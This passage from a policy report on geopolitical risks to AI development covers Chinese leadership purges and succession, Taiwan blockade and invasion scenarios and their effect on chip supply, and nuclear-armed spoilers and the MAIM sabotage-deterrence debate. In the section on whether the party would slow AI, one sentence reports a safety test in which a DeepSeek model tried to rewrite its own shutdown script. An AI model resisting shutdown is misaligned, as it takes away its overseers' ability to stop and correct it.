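These disputes resemble the mildest grade of fragmentation in the United States, because the companies and provinces aren't openly defying orders. The disputes give reason to doubt that China carries out policy as a single actor, but not that its leaders can choose a policy.

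### Three more severe branches

A crisis in the top leadership could also make that second premise false. The table separates three possibilities that people often group together as "instability". In the third, the leadership remains united but has decided not to race.

| Branch | What happens | Who holds the compute | Who holds the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession without an agreed heir | Xi dies, falls ill or leaves office, and rivals compete for his authority | Companies and state operators, which must guess whose orders will last | Company laboratories, though every faction can run published models |
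| Split between party and army | Commanders refuse the party leaders' orders or act without them | Civilian operators, unless troops seize their sites | Mostly civilian engineers, whose help the army would need |
| A party that slows AI | Leaders restrict AI because they fear losing control | The same operators, under tighter licences | Companies, which may have to keep new models private |

In a succession struggle, winning over a few executives could matter more than capturing buildings. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that one company leases a fifth of China's data centre capacity. If party leaders split with the army, they would have trouble protecting data centres, because the armed police who might guard them also answer to the Central Military Commission, which commands the army.

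### Reading the purges

China's leadership has lost unusually many members. NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) reports that only 279 of the 376 full and alternate members named to the party's Central Committee in 2022 attended its October meeting. A year earlier, 315 attended, which Brookings' *Assessing China's Fourth Plenum* described as the lowest turnout since Mao.

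The Central Committee's October plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior officials from the Party, including Zhang Youxia, the most senior general until January, and Jin Zhuanglong, a former minister of industry and information technology (黃, 2026, *中共五中全會出席率創歷史最低！33高官遭開除黨籍 「他」終於現身閉幕式*). Xinhua's official *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) claims success in removing "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military", a phrase that could refer to bribery or to a plot.

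Wuthnow's *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* tests four explanations for the military purges against the careers of 43 officers purged between 2023 and the end of 2025. The explanations are that Xi is cleaning up one corrupt network, that one faction is destroying another, that Xi is removing possible threats to himself, and that he wants the whole army readier for war.

Wuthnow thinks readiness best explains the pattern among the 43 purged officers. Up to June 2024, 13 of the 15 officers purged came from the missile force or weapons procurement. After Xi called for a wider campaign that month, 21 of the next 25 came from elsewhere, and most were operational commanders. Few of the officers fit the "Fujian clique" that many analysts suspected around two of the purged leaders, He Weidong and Miao Hua. Only three of the 43 came from Fujian, counting He and Miao, and only four had served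 in the army group where the clique supposedly formed.

Wuthnow's analysis is careful, but its evidence is poor. Wuthnow finds that 18 of the 43 officers had some connection to He, but that means little without knowing how many officers who kept their jobs had one too. Career records also don't include private conversations, and Wuthnow accepts that hidden networks could exist. RSIS's *What Zhang Youxia’s Purge Could Mean for China’s 21st Party Congress* (2026) gives more weight to politics because it finds accusations of faction-building in the official language about Zhang. Wuthnow warns that officials may have invented such charges to justify a decision made for other reasons.

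In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, Saunders thinks the purges may have ended a tacit bargain in which the party let the army run its own affairs in return for loyalty. Xi could now promote younger generals, strengthen the army's internal monitors, keep removing commanders before they become powerful, or have civilian security agencies watch the army. Saunders expects him to rely mostly on promoting younger generals, with somewhat better monitoring. Constant purges might frighten generals into trying to remove Xi.

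Neither Wuthnow nor Saunders presents a split as imminent. Xi has shown that he can remove almost any general. Saunders is more worried about the next leader, who would almost certainly know fewer officers and have less power within the party than Xi, and might have to return some independence to the army.

### Who comes after Xi

The party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027. *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reports that many people expect Xi, now 73, to seek a fourth term. *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (Infobae, 2026) notes that he has no heir apparent.

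According to Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma*, Xi is unlikely to choose an heir early, and the succession is unlikely to be orderly because rival networks will compete and the party's rules are easy to manipulate. In The New York Times' *In China, a forbidden question looms, who leads after Xi?* (2025), the political scientist Victor Shih predicts that Xi will keep several candidates, who will wage "low-grade power struggles" with one another. Lowy Institute's *After Xi* examines scenarios from sudden death to a coup but does not predict any of them.

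The most relevant precedent is the brief power struggle that followed Mao's death in September 1976. Within a month, his successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested four of the most powerful radicals with the help of senior military and security figures. Hua lost power to Deng Xiaoping over the next few years. A similar struggle today might leave data centres running normally but executives unsure whose instructions to follow.

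Some claims about succession rest on little evidence. Jamestown Foundation's *Terminal Authority* builds three scenarios for Xi's position partly from unusual events and rumours. In October 2026, Hu Chunhua, once a favourite to succeed Xi, wasn't in his reserved seat at a ceremony, and rumours spread that he had disappeared. He then appeared on television at the Central Committee meeting, according to 黃. A planner who raised the probability of a crisis after the ceremony would have had to lower it within days.

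### Would the party slow AI down?

The party has hurt successful companies before. In 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to begin, then spent months imposing new rules on the technology industry. AI could worry party leaders more than Ant's online lending did. In a recent test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time, and 12% with the provider's filters on.

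There is little sign of a deliberate slowdown so far. Moonshot published its strongest model in November, after the government proposed its export controls. An accidental slowdown seems more likely. Analysts cited by Loo warn that tighter discipline may discourage local initiative and harm innovation, since officials who fear investigation have good reason to avoid risky projects.

### The case for unity

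China has successfully concentrated its resources in much worse conditions. It tested an atomic bomb in 1964, soon after a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, during the Cultural Revolution. *AI 2027* forecasts a similar effort, in which China gathers its new chips at one site. Kritik Bakis observes that Beijing can set production targets and direct investment in ways that Washington can't.

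The idle centres could serve as a reserve of computing power. Figures that 赛格大道 quotes from a government research institute imply that about 2.4 billion chip-hours went unused in 2025, equivalent to roughly 270,000 chips running all year. But the chips are of different types and spread across hundreds of sites, so training one model on them would require the decentralised methods discussed earlier. Many of the chips might also be too weak to be worth including.

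A better plan would be to direct new chips to the largest company sites. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap electricity, companies have built or planned data centres with 12.5 gigawatts of capacity. The central government could probably pool much of the country's best compute within a year or two if Xi insisted. This would be much harder during a succession struggle, when executives and governors might delay until they knew who had won.

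### Planning value

A government that wants a treaty with China should worry most about whether Beijing can enforce it. If 500 computing centres each had an independent 1% chance of hiding some chips, the chance that at least one did so would be over 99%. Negotiators should therefore design limits that still work if a few centres cheat, and ask for electricity records as well as official chip counts. Local officials now have a reason to exaggerate their capacity, but under a treaty they would have a reason to hide it. The treaty should also cover Chinese companies' data centres in countries such as Malaysia. A joint chip count at one provincial site would be an easy way to test whether local officials will admit inspectors when Beijing orders them to.

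A weaker China would also affect how much time American companies can spend on safety. If China's lag in AI grew from six months to 18, they could spend an extra year on safety and still be ahead. The best sign of this would be a lag that kept growing on private benchmarks. Expulsions from the Central Committee are a poor sign, because engineers at companies like Moonshot can keep working through a purge of generals.

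The same purges could make China more dangerous. In *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), Wuthnow argues that short-term disruption could eventually produce a more centralised and powerful army. Before then, an insecure leader might trust AI systems more than his generals, or hear only good news about both. By early 2026 the Central Military Commission had shrunk to Xi and one other member, so in an emergency an American official might struggle to find anyone else with the authority to discuss it.

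Washington should be careful not to treat this danger as weakness. Tighter export controls could convince a frightened Chinese leader that time was running out, even if they might look attractive against a struggling rival. More ways to reach Chinese decision makers would be useful in either case. The two governments could name deputies for their AI incident channel and connect it to party and military offices as well as diplomats.

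The 2027 party congress will offer evidence of whether Xi has chosen an heir. Hu Jintao and Xi both became vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission before they became leader, so appointing a younger civilian to that post would suggest that he has. If no such civilian is appointed, other governments should plan for a succession with no agreed winner and test the incident channel with someone other than Xi's closest aides.

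## Taiwan crises with causes and consequences of their own

In this branch, a crisis over Taiwan begins for political reasons but still changes the course of AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Chinese Communist Party has claimed the island since 1949, and 23 million people live there under a government they elect. A new leader in Beijing might want a success over Taiwan or might be too insecure to risk a failure there, and AI would have little to do with either decision.

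### Taiwan as a plot device

The summary of *AI 2027* mentions Taiwan once, as a place from which China smuggles chips. According to the essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, Chinese leaders in the full story consider invading or blockading the island only because America has more compute.

*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a reply to *AI 2027*, gives Taiwan a larger part. China brings forward a planned invasion to late 2026 because it is short of compute. Engineers at TSMC then destroy their own factory, which keeps superhuman AI from arriving that decade. A year later, "Taiwan is already a memory". The sabotage is almost the only Taiwanese decision in the story; some trade restrictions get half a sentence. The story never mentions the island's president, parties or voters.

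Plans for cooperation can overlook Taiwan too. In explaining how Plan A would control the chip supply, Astral Codex Ten describes the places outside the United States and China that make AI chips as "client states kept on very short leashes".

### Causes in Taiwan's own politics

Lai Ching-te became Taiwan's president on May 20, 2024. Three days later, China began two days of military exercises around the island. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, by the American think tank CSIS, quotes Chinese officials who called the exercises a punishment for "separatist acts". Lai's inaugural speech in Taipei set off the confrontation, and AI played no part in causing it.

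Lai's party doesn't control parliament. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026) reports that the resulting gridlock has delayed advanced air defences. The next presidential and parliamentary elections are in January 2028. The consultancy Continuum Economics thinks China's coast guard could restrict shipping before the vote to help friendlier candidates, or afterwards if Beijing dislikes the result. It judges that Chinese pressure partly worked in the 2024 election but not in 2020, so Beijing can't be sure how voters would react.

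A formal declaration of independence would be much more dangerous. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, thinks an event of this kind could lead to war in the short term. Without such a trigger, the company expects Chinese leaders to concentrate on domestic problems and military preparations. It thinks those preparations could allow a "war of choice" after 2027, which would need no trigger.

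An accident could also start a crisis. In February 2024, two Chinese men drowned near Kinmen, a Taiwanese island just off the Chinese coast, while fleeing a Taiwanese coast guard boat. China responded with regular patrols there. CSIS's *Responding to a More Coercive Chinese Coast Guard* notes that Chinese official media soon suggested extending this "Kinmen model" to the whole Taiwan Strait.

The patrols have since spread. In July 2026, China sent a coast guard fleet to replace one already east of Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *China launches coast guard patrol east of Taiwan despite international pushback* (2026). gCaptain's *Taiwan Says China Harassing Shipping With East Coast Patrol* (2026) reports that Taiwan sent ships to shadow another patrol around the end of October. Both coast guards claim authority over the same water, so a collision could lead to a crisis that neither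 government planned.

### Five forms of crisis

"A Taiwan crisis" can mean several things, with very different effects on chips. The warning times in this table are rough judgements, except for the 48 hours.

| Form | What happens | Warning | Effect on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs quarantine | China's coast guard makes ships follow Chinese customs rules | 48 hours' formal notice, after months of patrols | Small if fuel gets through |
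| Blockade | Chinese forces stop ships, if necessary with mines and missiles | Days to weeks, less if it begins as an exercise | Production falls as fuel runs out, and stops within about nine weeks if nothing gets in |
| Seizure of outlying islands | Troops take Kinmen or other small islands | Hours to days | None directly |
| Invasion | China lands an army on the main island | Weeks to months | Production stops almost at once, perhaps for years |
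| Political settlement | Taipei accepts Chinese terms under pressure | Months to years | Factories keep running, but Beijing may influence who gets the chips |

**A quarantine** could begin with China requiring all cargo ships and tankers bound for Taiwan to file customs declarations with it. In the CSIS scenario, Chinese crews may board ships that refuse, and the owners risk fines and the loss of the Chinese market. In a milder version, China could start withdrawing its vessels after about a week if most companies complied, according to Taiwan News. It would then have shown that it could control Taiwan's trade at will.

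Advanced chips usually leave Taiwan by air, so checks on ships might not delay them. The checks would disrupt the factories only if the island ran short of fuel or imported chemicals.

Lowy Institute's *How Beijing could throttle Taiwan without firing a shot* argues that a quarantine could work. Quiggin (2026), in *China's last best hope for conquering Taiwan has already failed*, replies that a quarantine has no legal basis and works only if the other side complies. When President Kennedy declared a "quarantine" of Cuba in 1962, the Soviet Union complied to avoid a war.

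But shipping companies care about insurance as well as law. Tang's *The Insurance Trigger* describes how, in 2026, insurers stopped covering war risks in the Persian Gulf and tanker transits fell from 138 to under eight within days. Many owners would probably have stayed away anyway because of the war in the region. Still, a shipowner who doubts China's legal right to inspect a tanker may be unwilling to risk the tanker on that judgment.

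**A blockade** is an act of war, and it would also hurt China more than a quarantine would. ASPI, an Australian think tank, points out that most shipments through the Taiwan Strait are Chinese imports and exports. A quarantine would probably disrupt them very little, but the risk of fighting during a blockade could keep foreign ships away from Chinese ports as well.

**Seizing Kinmen** would be easy for China, but it might turn Taiwan further against China and strengthen Taiwan's ties with the United States. The main danger to chip supplies would be that frightened insurers and airlines stopped serving Taiwan altogether.

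**A political settlement** could come without any fighting. ASPI's *The Taiwan scenarios 1* judges that Xi Jinping probably prefers to wear Taiwan down gradually. Blanchette and Brands's *Not Just Boots on the Beach* examines four ways China could apply such pressure without a blockade or an invasion. The settlement might be between Beijing and Washington. For example, the United States could loosen its export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's technology, in return for an end to the crisis. A president who didn't think AI was very important might see this as a small concession.

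### Wargames of an invasion and a blockade

In 2023, CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* reported on 24 runs of a wargame in which China invades Taiwan. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, the game was set in 2026, each turn covered 3.5 days, and most runs lasted three to four weeks of game time. Teams of experts gave the orders, and rules based partly on past battles determined the outcomes. In most runs, the United States, Japan and Taiwan defeated the invasion. They lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members, and the war devastated Taiwan's economy.

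*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports on 26 wargames about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in 2028. China had four levels of force, from coast guard boardings to a wider war, and Taiwan and the United States had four levels of their own. The designers fixed both sides' levels in 21 games and let the players choose them in the other five. A model calculated how many ships got through each week, for up to 20 weeks, and how this affected Taiwan's electricity supply.

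Fuel was the biggest weakness. Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy and makes almost half its electricity from liquefied natural gas and another 30% from coal, according to FDD (2025), another American think tank. In Cancian's games, natural gas ran out in about ten days. Without new supplies, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20 weeks.

When a simulated Chinese blockade let nothing through, Taiwan's electricity production fell to 20% of normal by the ninth week, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). That is enough only for emergency services. All manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops at that level, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). With larger stockpiles and other preparations, Taiwan would still have about 80% of its electricity in the eighth week. If it had given up coal and nuclear power and relied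 more on gas, it would have only 20% by then.

The outcome depended heavily on how much force each side used:

- When China used only its coast guard and other nonmilitary vessels, Taiwan's armed forces could defeat the effort.
- When China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out of the fighting, China destroyed 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan.
- In one game where American forces escorted convoys, electricity fell to 35% of normal but recovered by the end. Over 100 merchant ships were lost.
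- In two of the five games without fixed levels, the fighting grew into a general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

These games are good evidence about fuel and ships but poor evidence about whether Taiwan would give in, because their designers assumed it would resist. The designers also excluded nuclear weapons. FDD's exercise instead started from the premise that China would use friction rather than force to make Taiwan capitulate. A real Taiwanese government would have to decide whether to ration electricity, whether chip factories should have power while homes went dark, and whether its own ships should file Chinese customs papers. Taiwan's president and parliament disagree about air defences, and they might disagree about all of these decisions too.

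### How likely is a conflict?

The essay on Taiwan war timelines cites odds from Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money. Manifold gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027, which the essay considers a bit high, and a 37% chance before 2030. If there is no invasion by the end of 2027, those odds imply about a 10% chance in each of 2028 and 2029. The odds are at least several months old.

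American intelligence agencies are more reassuring. According to The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?*, their latest annual assessment finds that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027". The article also cites *The Economist*, which saw a growing consensus that a full-scale attack within 18 months was unlikely, but worried that the agencies might have political reasons to play down the threat.

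Neither forecast covers every crisis on the list. A quarantine is probably more likely than an invasion, because China would lose less and could reverse it more easily, but the invasion odds don't include it. Neither 22% nor 37% is therefore a good estimate of the chance that a planner who buys chips from Taiwan will lose that supply. A quarantine might get China what it wants without an invasion, and some quarantines would leave the factories running.

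The essay argues that war could come before leaders on either side take advanced AI seriously. That now seems less likely, because Trump and Xi have discussed AI at two summits since September. But a Taiwanese election or a collision at sea could still start a crisis whatever they think about AI.

### What happens when new chips stop arriving

A crisis over Taiwan would cut off new chips, but those already in data centres elsewhere would keep working. For illustration, if the world had 100 units of compute and lost 80% of the 130 it would normally add in the next year, it would end that year with 126 units instead of 230.

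100 + 0.2 × 130 = 126

The world would have 126 units instead of 230. Compute would still have grown, but by 26% instead of 130%.

Current estimates are similar. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Plan A's scenario has about 200 million by the start of 2029. At the implied growth rate of roughly 2.3-fold a year, the total would be about 36 million at the end of 2026. This is a projection, though *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* assumes a similar rate of 2.25-fold for chip production.

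Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, according to 3DTested's *US govt warned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, Tim Cook and Lisa Su*, which isn't a strong source. But *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) says Taiwan makes virtually all leading AI chips. The table shows what would happen if the world lost 90% of new supply from January 2027.

| Installed compute (millions of H100 equivalents) | No crisis | 90% of new supply lost |
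|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 36 | 36 |
| End of 2027 | 83 | 41 |
| End of 2028 | 191 | 52 |

After one year the world would have about half the compute otherwise expected, and after two years about a quarter. The table assumes that the remaining factories keep growing at the normal rate and that no old chips break. The factories could grow faster because demand for their products would be high, but at first they might struggle to replace Taiwanese packaging.

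Nobody knows how long the shortage would last. The essay on war timelines cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production could fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. A small number of engineers hold much of TSMC's expertise, so recovery would depend on where they were as well as on the factories.

AI would keep improving for a while. Even the largest data centre holds only a small share of the world's compute, so a government or group of companies could train a much larger model by pooling existing chips. Researchers would also continue to find better algorithms, but they would have fewer chips for experiments than planned and would have to compete with customers for them.

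### Would China attack to stop an American lead?

Some people think China might attack Taiwan to keep the United States from gaining an unbeatable lead in AI. One reader of *AI 2027* commented that if the Chinese government took the story seriously, it should probably "blockade Taiwan tomorrow". Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain Beijing's main consideration, but warn that fear of falling behind in AI could give it another reason to act, and to do so before American factories can replace Taiwan's.

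AI would give Chinese leaders a good reason to attack Taiwan only if they believed that AI would soon bring decisive power. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought in 2025 that it was unclear whether they did, because China seemed more interested in using AI in robots and other products than in building superintelligence. Chinese leaders have paid more attention to AI since then, but they could worry about losing control of it without believing that being a few months behind means defeat.

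They would also have to think that China couldn't catch up in peacetime. So far, Chinese public models have stayed within months of American ones despite a much larger gap in compute. A sudden American breakthrough could change this, especially if it came from a secret model that Beijing knew about only through spies.

The argument also requires an attack to hurt the United States more than China, which is only partly right. American companies buy far more of the chips, so they would lose more new ones, but they would keep the stock they have. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China 10%, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, they would have about 26 million and 3.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. China's own factories probably made no more than about 0.8 million that year. Even if they doubled their output every year and the United States received no new chips,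 China would need about four years to catch up.

China would lose chips too, because the United States would almost certainly stop legal sales to China and crack down on smuggling. A war would stop the American lead from growing but leave the United States ahead for years. That might appeal to a patient leader who expected AI to progress slowly. It would do little for one who feared superintelligence next year, because American laboratories might already have enough chips to build it. An attack makes the most sense years before superintelligence arrives, when leaders have the least reason to believe it is a danger.

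Finally, the attack would have to be worth the risk. China usually lost in CSIS's invasion war games, and CSIS warns that failure to occupy Taiwan might threaten the party's hold on power. A quarantine would be less dangerous, but it would slow American AI only if it stopped chip exports, which would give Washington a strong reason to fight.

So AI alone is a poor reason for China to attack Taiwan. But it could affect the timing of an attack that Beijing wanted for other reasons, particularly if American officials kept describing AI as a race for permanent dominance.

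### Do chips protect Taiwan?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry keeps the peace, because China needs the chips and the United States would fight to protect them.

Taiwan's chip industry deters China less than it once did. American export controls already keep most of the best chips out of China, so Beijing has less to lose if Taiwan's factories stop. It could still lose smuggled AI chips, the use of rented data centres abroad, and the ordinary Taiwanese chips in Chinese phones and cars. But the Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification and may accept a chip shortage, as it may accept sanctions.

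The American half is stronger for now. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in 2025, including ones for Nvidia, and has committed over $100 billion to factories, packaging and research there. But until the packaging plants are ready, chips made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan to be packaged. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect the United States to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. TSMC's newer factories in Japan and Germany won't help much with AI, because they mostly make less advanced chips.

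As TSMC expands production in Arizona, the United States will have one less reason to defend Taiwan, which weakens the island's "silicon shield". But China will also have less to gain by cutting off the US chip supply, which weakens the case for preventive war. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. Washington also has strategic reasons to defend Taiwan that don't depend on chips, and China wanted the island before TSMC existed.

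Threatening to destroy the factories could deter an attacker who wanted to use them, but would help one who only wanted to keep them from the United States. The shield gives almost no protection against a quarantine that lets chip exports continue, since foreign customers might press Taipei to accept the new rules to keep the chips coming.

### Planning value

Taiwan's most useful preparation for an AI supply crisis may be to store more fuel. Cancian recommends larger energy reserves, sturdier power infrastructure, and contracts for gas tankers that can keep sailing in an emergency. After a June 2026 exercise about a Chinese quarantine, Lai ordered better coordination at sea and communication with commercial ships, according to Focus Taiwan's *Lai orders stronger maritime resilience after China quarantine drill* (2026). Better coordination and communication would help Taiwan respond in the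 first days, but it would need fuel to keep the factories running through the following weeks.

Insurers' decisions are a less useful warning here than in the earlier example of a chip reserve, because ships may stop as soon as insurers withdraw cover. Governments can reduce this danger by promising in advance to cover shipowners' losses, as Tang and Cancian both suggest. Planners could get an earlier warning by watching what Chinese patrols do to merchant ships. Continuum Economics' *Taiwan* lists inspections, boardings, searches and seizures as the next steps after radio requests, and would treat all four together as a full quarantine. A chip buyer could decide now to order its reserve after the first boarding, but with only 48 hours' notice of a quarantine, even that might be too late.

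Data centre operators can also prepare by learning to repair their chips. Suppose 5% of an operator's chips fail each year and it can't replace them. After four years, 81% would still work. If its technicians could repair half the failures, 90% would. For an operator with €1 billion worth of chips, the difference is about €90 million at normal prices, or €270 million if a shortage tripled them. Spending €5 million on spare parts and training would be worthwhile if the chance of such a shortage were above about 2%. These figures are invented, but even a probability much lower than the Manifold odds would exceed that threshold.

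Other countries could offer visas to Taiwanese chip engineers and their families, which would help chip production recover faster elsewhere. But if they advertised the offer during a crisis, people in Taiwan might conclude that their allies had given up on the island, and a rush to leave could help Beijing get the settlement it wants. It would be better to agree on the details quietly with Taipei and to train more engineers abroad in the meantime.

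Governments should also decide who would get scarce compute if the supply stopped growing. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, the president improvises a limit on how many chips the leading AI company may use. A real government could write a priority list in advance, with hospitals and power grids near the top, and check how much compute each of them needs. Ministries that expect AI to become cheaper every year should test their budgets against a year in which the price triples and no better model arrives. Services that run on existing models would be much safer than those that depend on future ones, because the existing models would still work.

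A pause in chip production would make a US–China limit on AI easier to verify, because inspectors would have far fewer new chips to track. But the pause wouldn't necessarily make AI development safer. If leaders came to see AI as a weapon during the fighting, they might pool their remaining chips in secret military projects, attack each other's data centres, and leave little time for safety research.

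If China imposed a quarantine on Taiwan, Taiwan's government would make the first decision. It would have two days to tell ships whether to file Chinese customs papers. Countries whose companies own those ships or buy Taiwanese chips should ask Taipei what it plans to tell the ships, and should tell Taipei whether they would help a captain who refused to file.

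## Russia and other nuclear-armed states as spoilers

China could slow American AI by cutting off the supply of Taiwanese chips. Russia has no comparable leverage over the AI industry and little hope of building a frontier model, but it has roughly 4,300 nuclear warheads. In this scenario, a nuclear-armed state that can't win the AI race tries to stop others from winning.

The word "spoiler" comes from research on civil wars. Stedman (1997), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, used it for leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Here, a spoiler is a state that can wreck an AI agreement, or a rival's lead in AI, but cannot win the AI race itself. This is broader than Stedman's definition because it includes threats as well as violence.

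A later version of the study, Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000), divides spoilers by what they want. Limited spoilers have a specific demand, such as safety for their followers. Greedy spoilers demand more when the risks are lower. Total spoilers want all the power and treat any compromise as a tactic. In Mozambique, the rebel group RENAMO threatened to return to war, but after the United Nations met its costly demands, RENAMO disarmed and accepted losing an election. In Angola, Jonas Savimbi signed a peace agreement, lost the election that followed and restarted the war, in which about 300,000 people died.

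A nuclear-armed state could obstruct AI in four ways:

- Sabotage: its hackers or agents damage a project, for example by corrupting a training run or destroying transformers. They may leave no proof of who sent them.
- Nuclear threat: its leaders warn that they might use nuclear weapons unless a project stops. The target has to know who is making the threat.
- Theft: its spies copy a model's weights. This narrows the leader's advantage but doesn't stop the project.
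- Refusal: it stays out of a treaty, and perhaps hosts data centres for companies that want to avoid the rules.

Refusal alone doesn't make a state a spoiler. India might decline to sign a treaty because it dislikes the terms, without threatening anybody.

The nuclear threat is the most alarming of the four and the hardest to use successfully. A state would have to conclude, early enough to act, that AI will undo its nuclear deterrent. It would then have to make a credible threat that changes the target's behaviour.

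### Could AI undo a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after a surprise attack. States protect this ability by hiding missiles in submarines and moving them on trucks. AI might help an attacker find these missiles by combining data from satellites, drones and underwater microphones. It might improve missile defence by tracking warheads faster and telling them apart from decoys. It might also help hackers disrupt the computers and radio links that carry launch orders. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) warns that a state with sole access to superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence altogether.

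The political scientist James Fearon doubts that advanced AI would make a disarming nuclear strike feasible, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse the strike against the real target. The defender could also add decoys or choose its submarines' routes by tossing coins, which no amount of intelligence can predict. If the oceans became transparent, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior.

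The chance that an attack destroys every launcher depends heavily on how many there are. The table gives this chance for different numbers of launchers, assuming that each one's fate is independent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 10 launchers | 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

Better tracking of launchers would frighten North Korea long before it gave anyone a safe first strike against Russia. A cyberattack on the command system is different because one flaw could disable many launchers at once. Fearon argues that states can disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed code tables. The effects would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

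Missile defence faces similar problems. An opponent can build more missiles, use ones that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles entirely. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

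These arguments are less reassuring if AI becomes vastly more intelligent than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if a planner assumes AI could do anything physics permits, no policy can protect against it. Even a brilliant design for a submarine detector needs factories, ships and crews, which would take time and be hard to hide. Russia, at least, seems unlikely to lose its deterrent within the next several years.

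Russian leaders might fear that American AI threatens their nuclear deterrent even if it does not. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Russia built the Poseidon nuclear torpedo to get around American missile defences, although those defences could not have stopped a large Russian missile attack. American officials who promise permanent dominance through AI could similarly frighten Moscow, even if the United States has no weapon that justifies the fear.

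### Would a rival see it coming?

A state that fears a rival's AI must decide when to act, and it may have very poor information. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though American agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years. A large chip purchase could also cause a false alarm if the buyer only wanted to offer ordinary cloud services.

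Spying can make matters worse, because an agent who enters a laboratory to check its progress can also steal its methods. The laboratory may respond with more secrecy, which makes its progress harder for rivals to judge.

Leaders may also ignore the evidence they see. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. That would make a preventive attack less likely now, but a government could then first take the danger seriously during a crisis, with no agreed way to discuss it.

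### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of how states would respond is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. They argue that if any state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. States that expect this may decide not to try.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM calls for sabotage before the rival has a weapon to use. It can escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centres. The early steps are meant to warn a rival while it can still back down.

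MAIM assumes projects are visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they are, because frontier data centres are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. Most laboratories also have weak security. The proposal would keep projects exposed by discouraging drastic efforts to harden them, and add inspections so rivals don't have to rely on spies.

Critics doubt that deterrence through mutual sabotage would be stable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI progress has no equivalent of a missile launch. A company can improve its models a little every month, and no single improvement gives a rival an obvious reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AIs design their successors. But companies will probably hand over this work gradually, and outsiders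 may be unable to tell whether humans still make the important decisions.

Proponents reply that deterrence can work without an exact red line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, yet no enemy has destroyed the grid. Proponents also expect the dangerous period of autonomous research to last months or years, which would give rivals time to act. AI Frontiers warns that it could be much shorter, perhaps days. Nobody has good evidence yet about how long it would last, so a plan that needs several months of warning is fragile.

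Another objection, by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that sabotage may not deter anyone. If giving up a project and losing it to sabotage cost about the same, the developer might as well continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing a project costs 20 and success is worth 100. If rivals have a 70% chance of stopping it, the expected gain from continuing is still 10:

0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10

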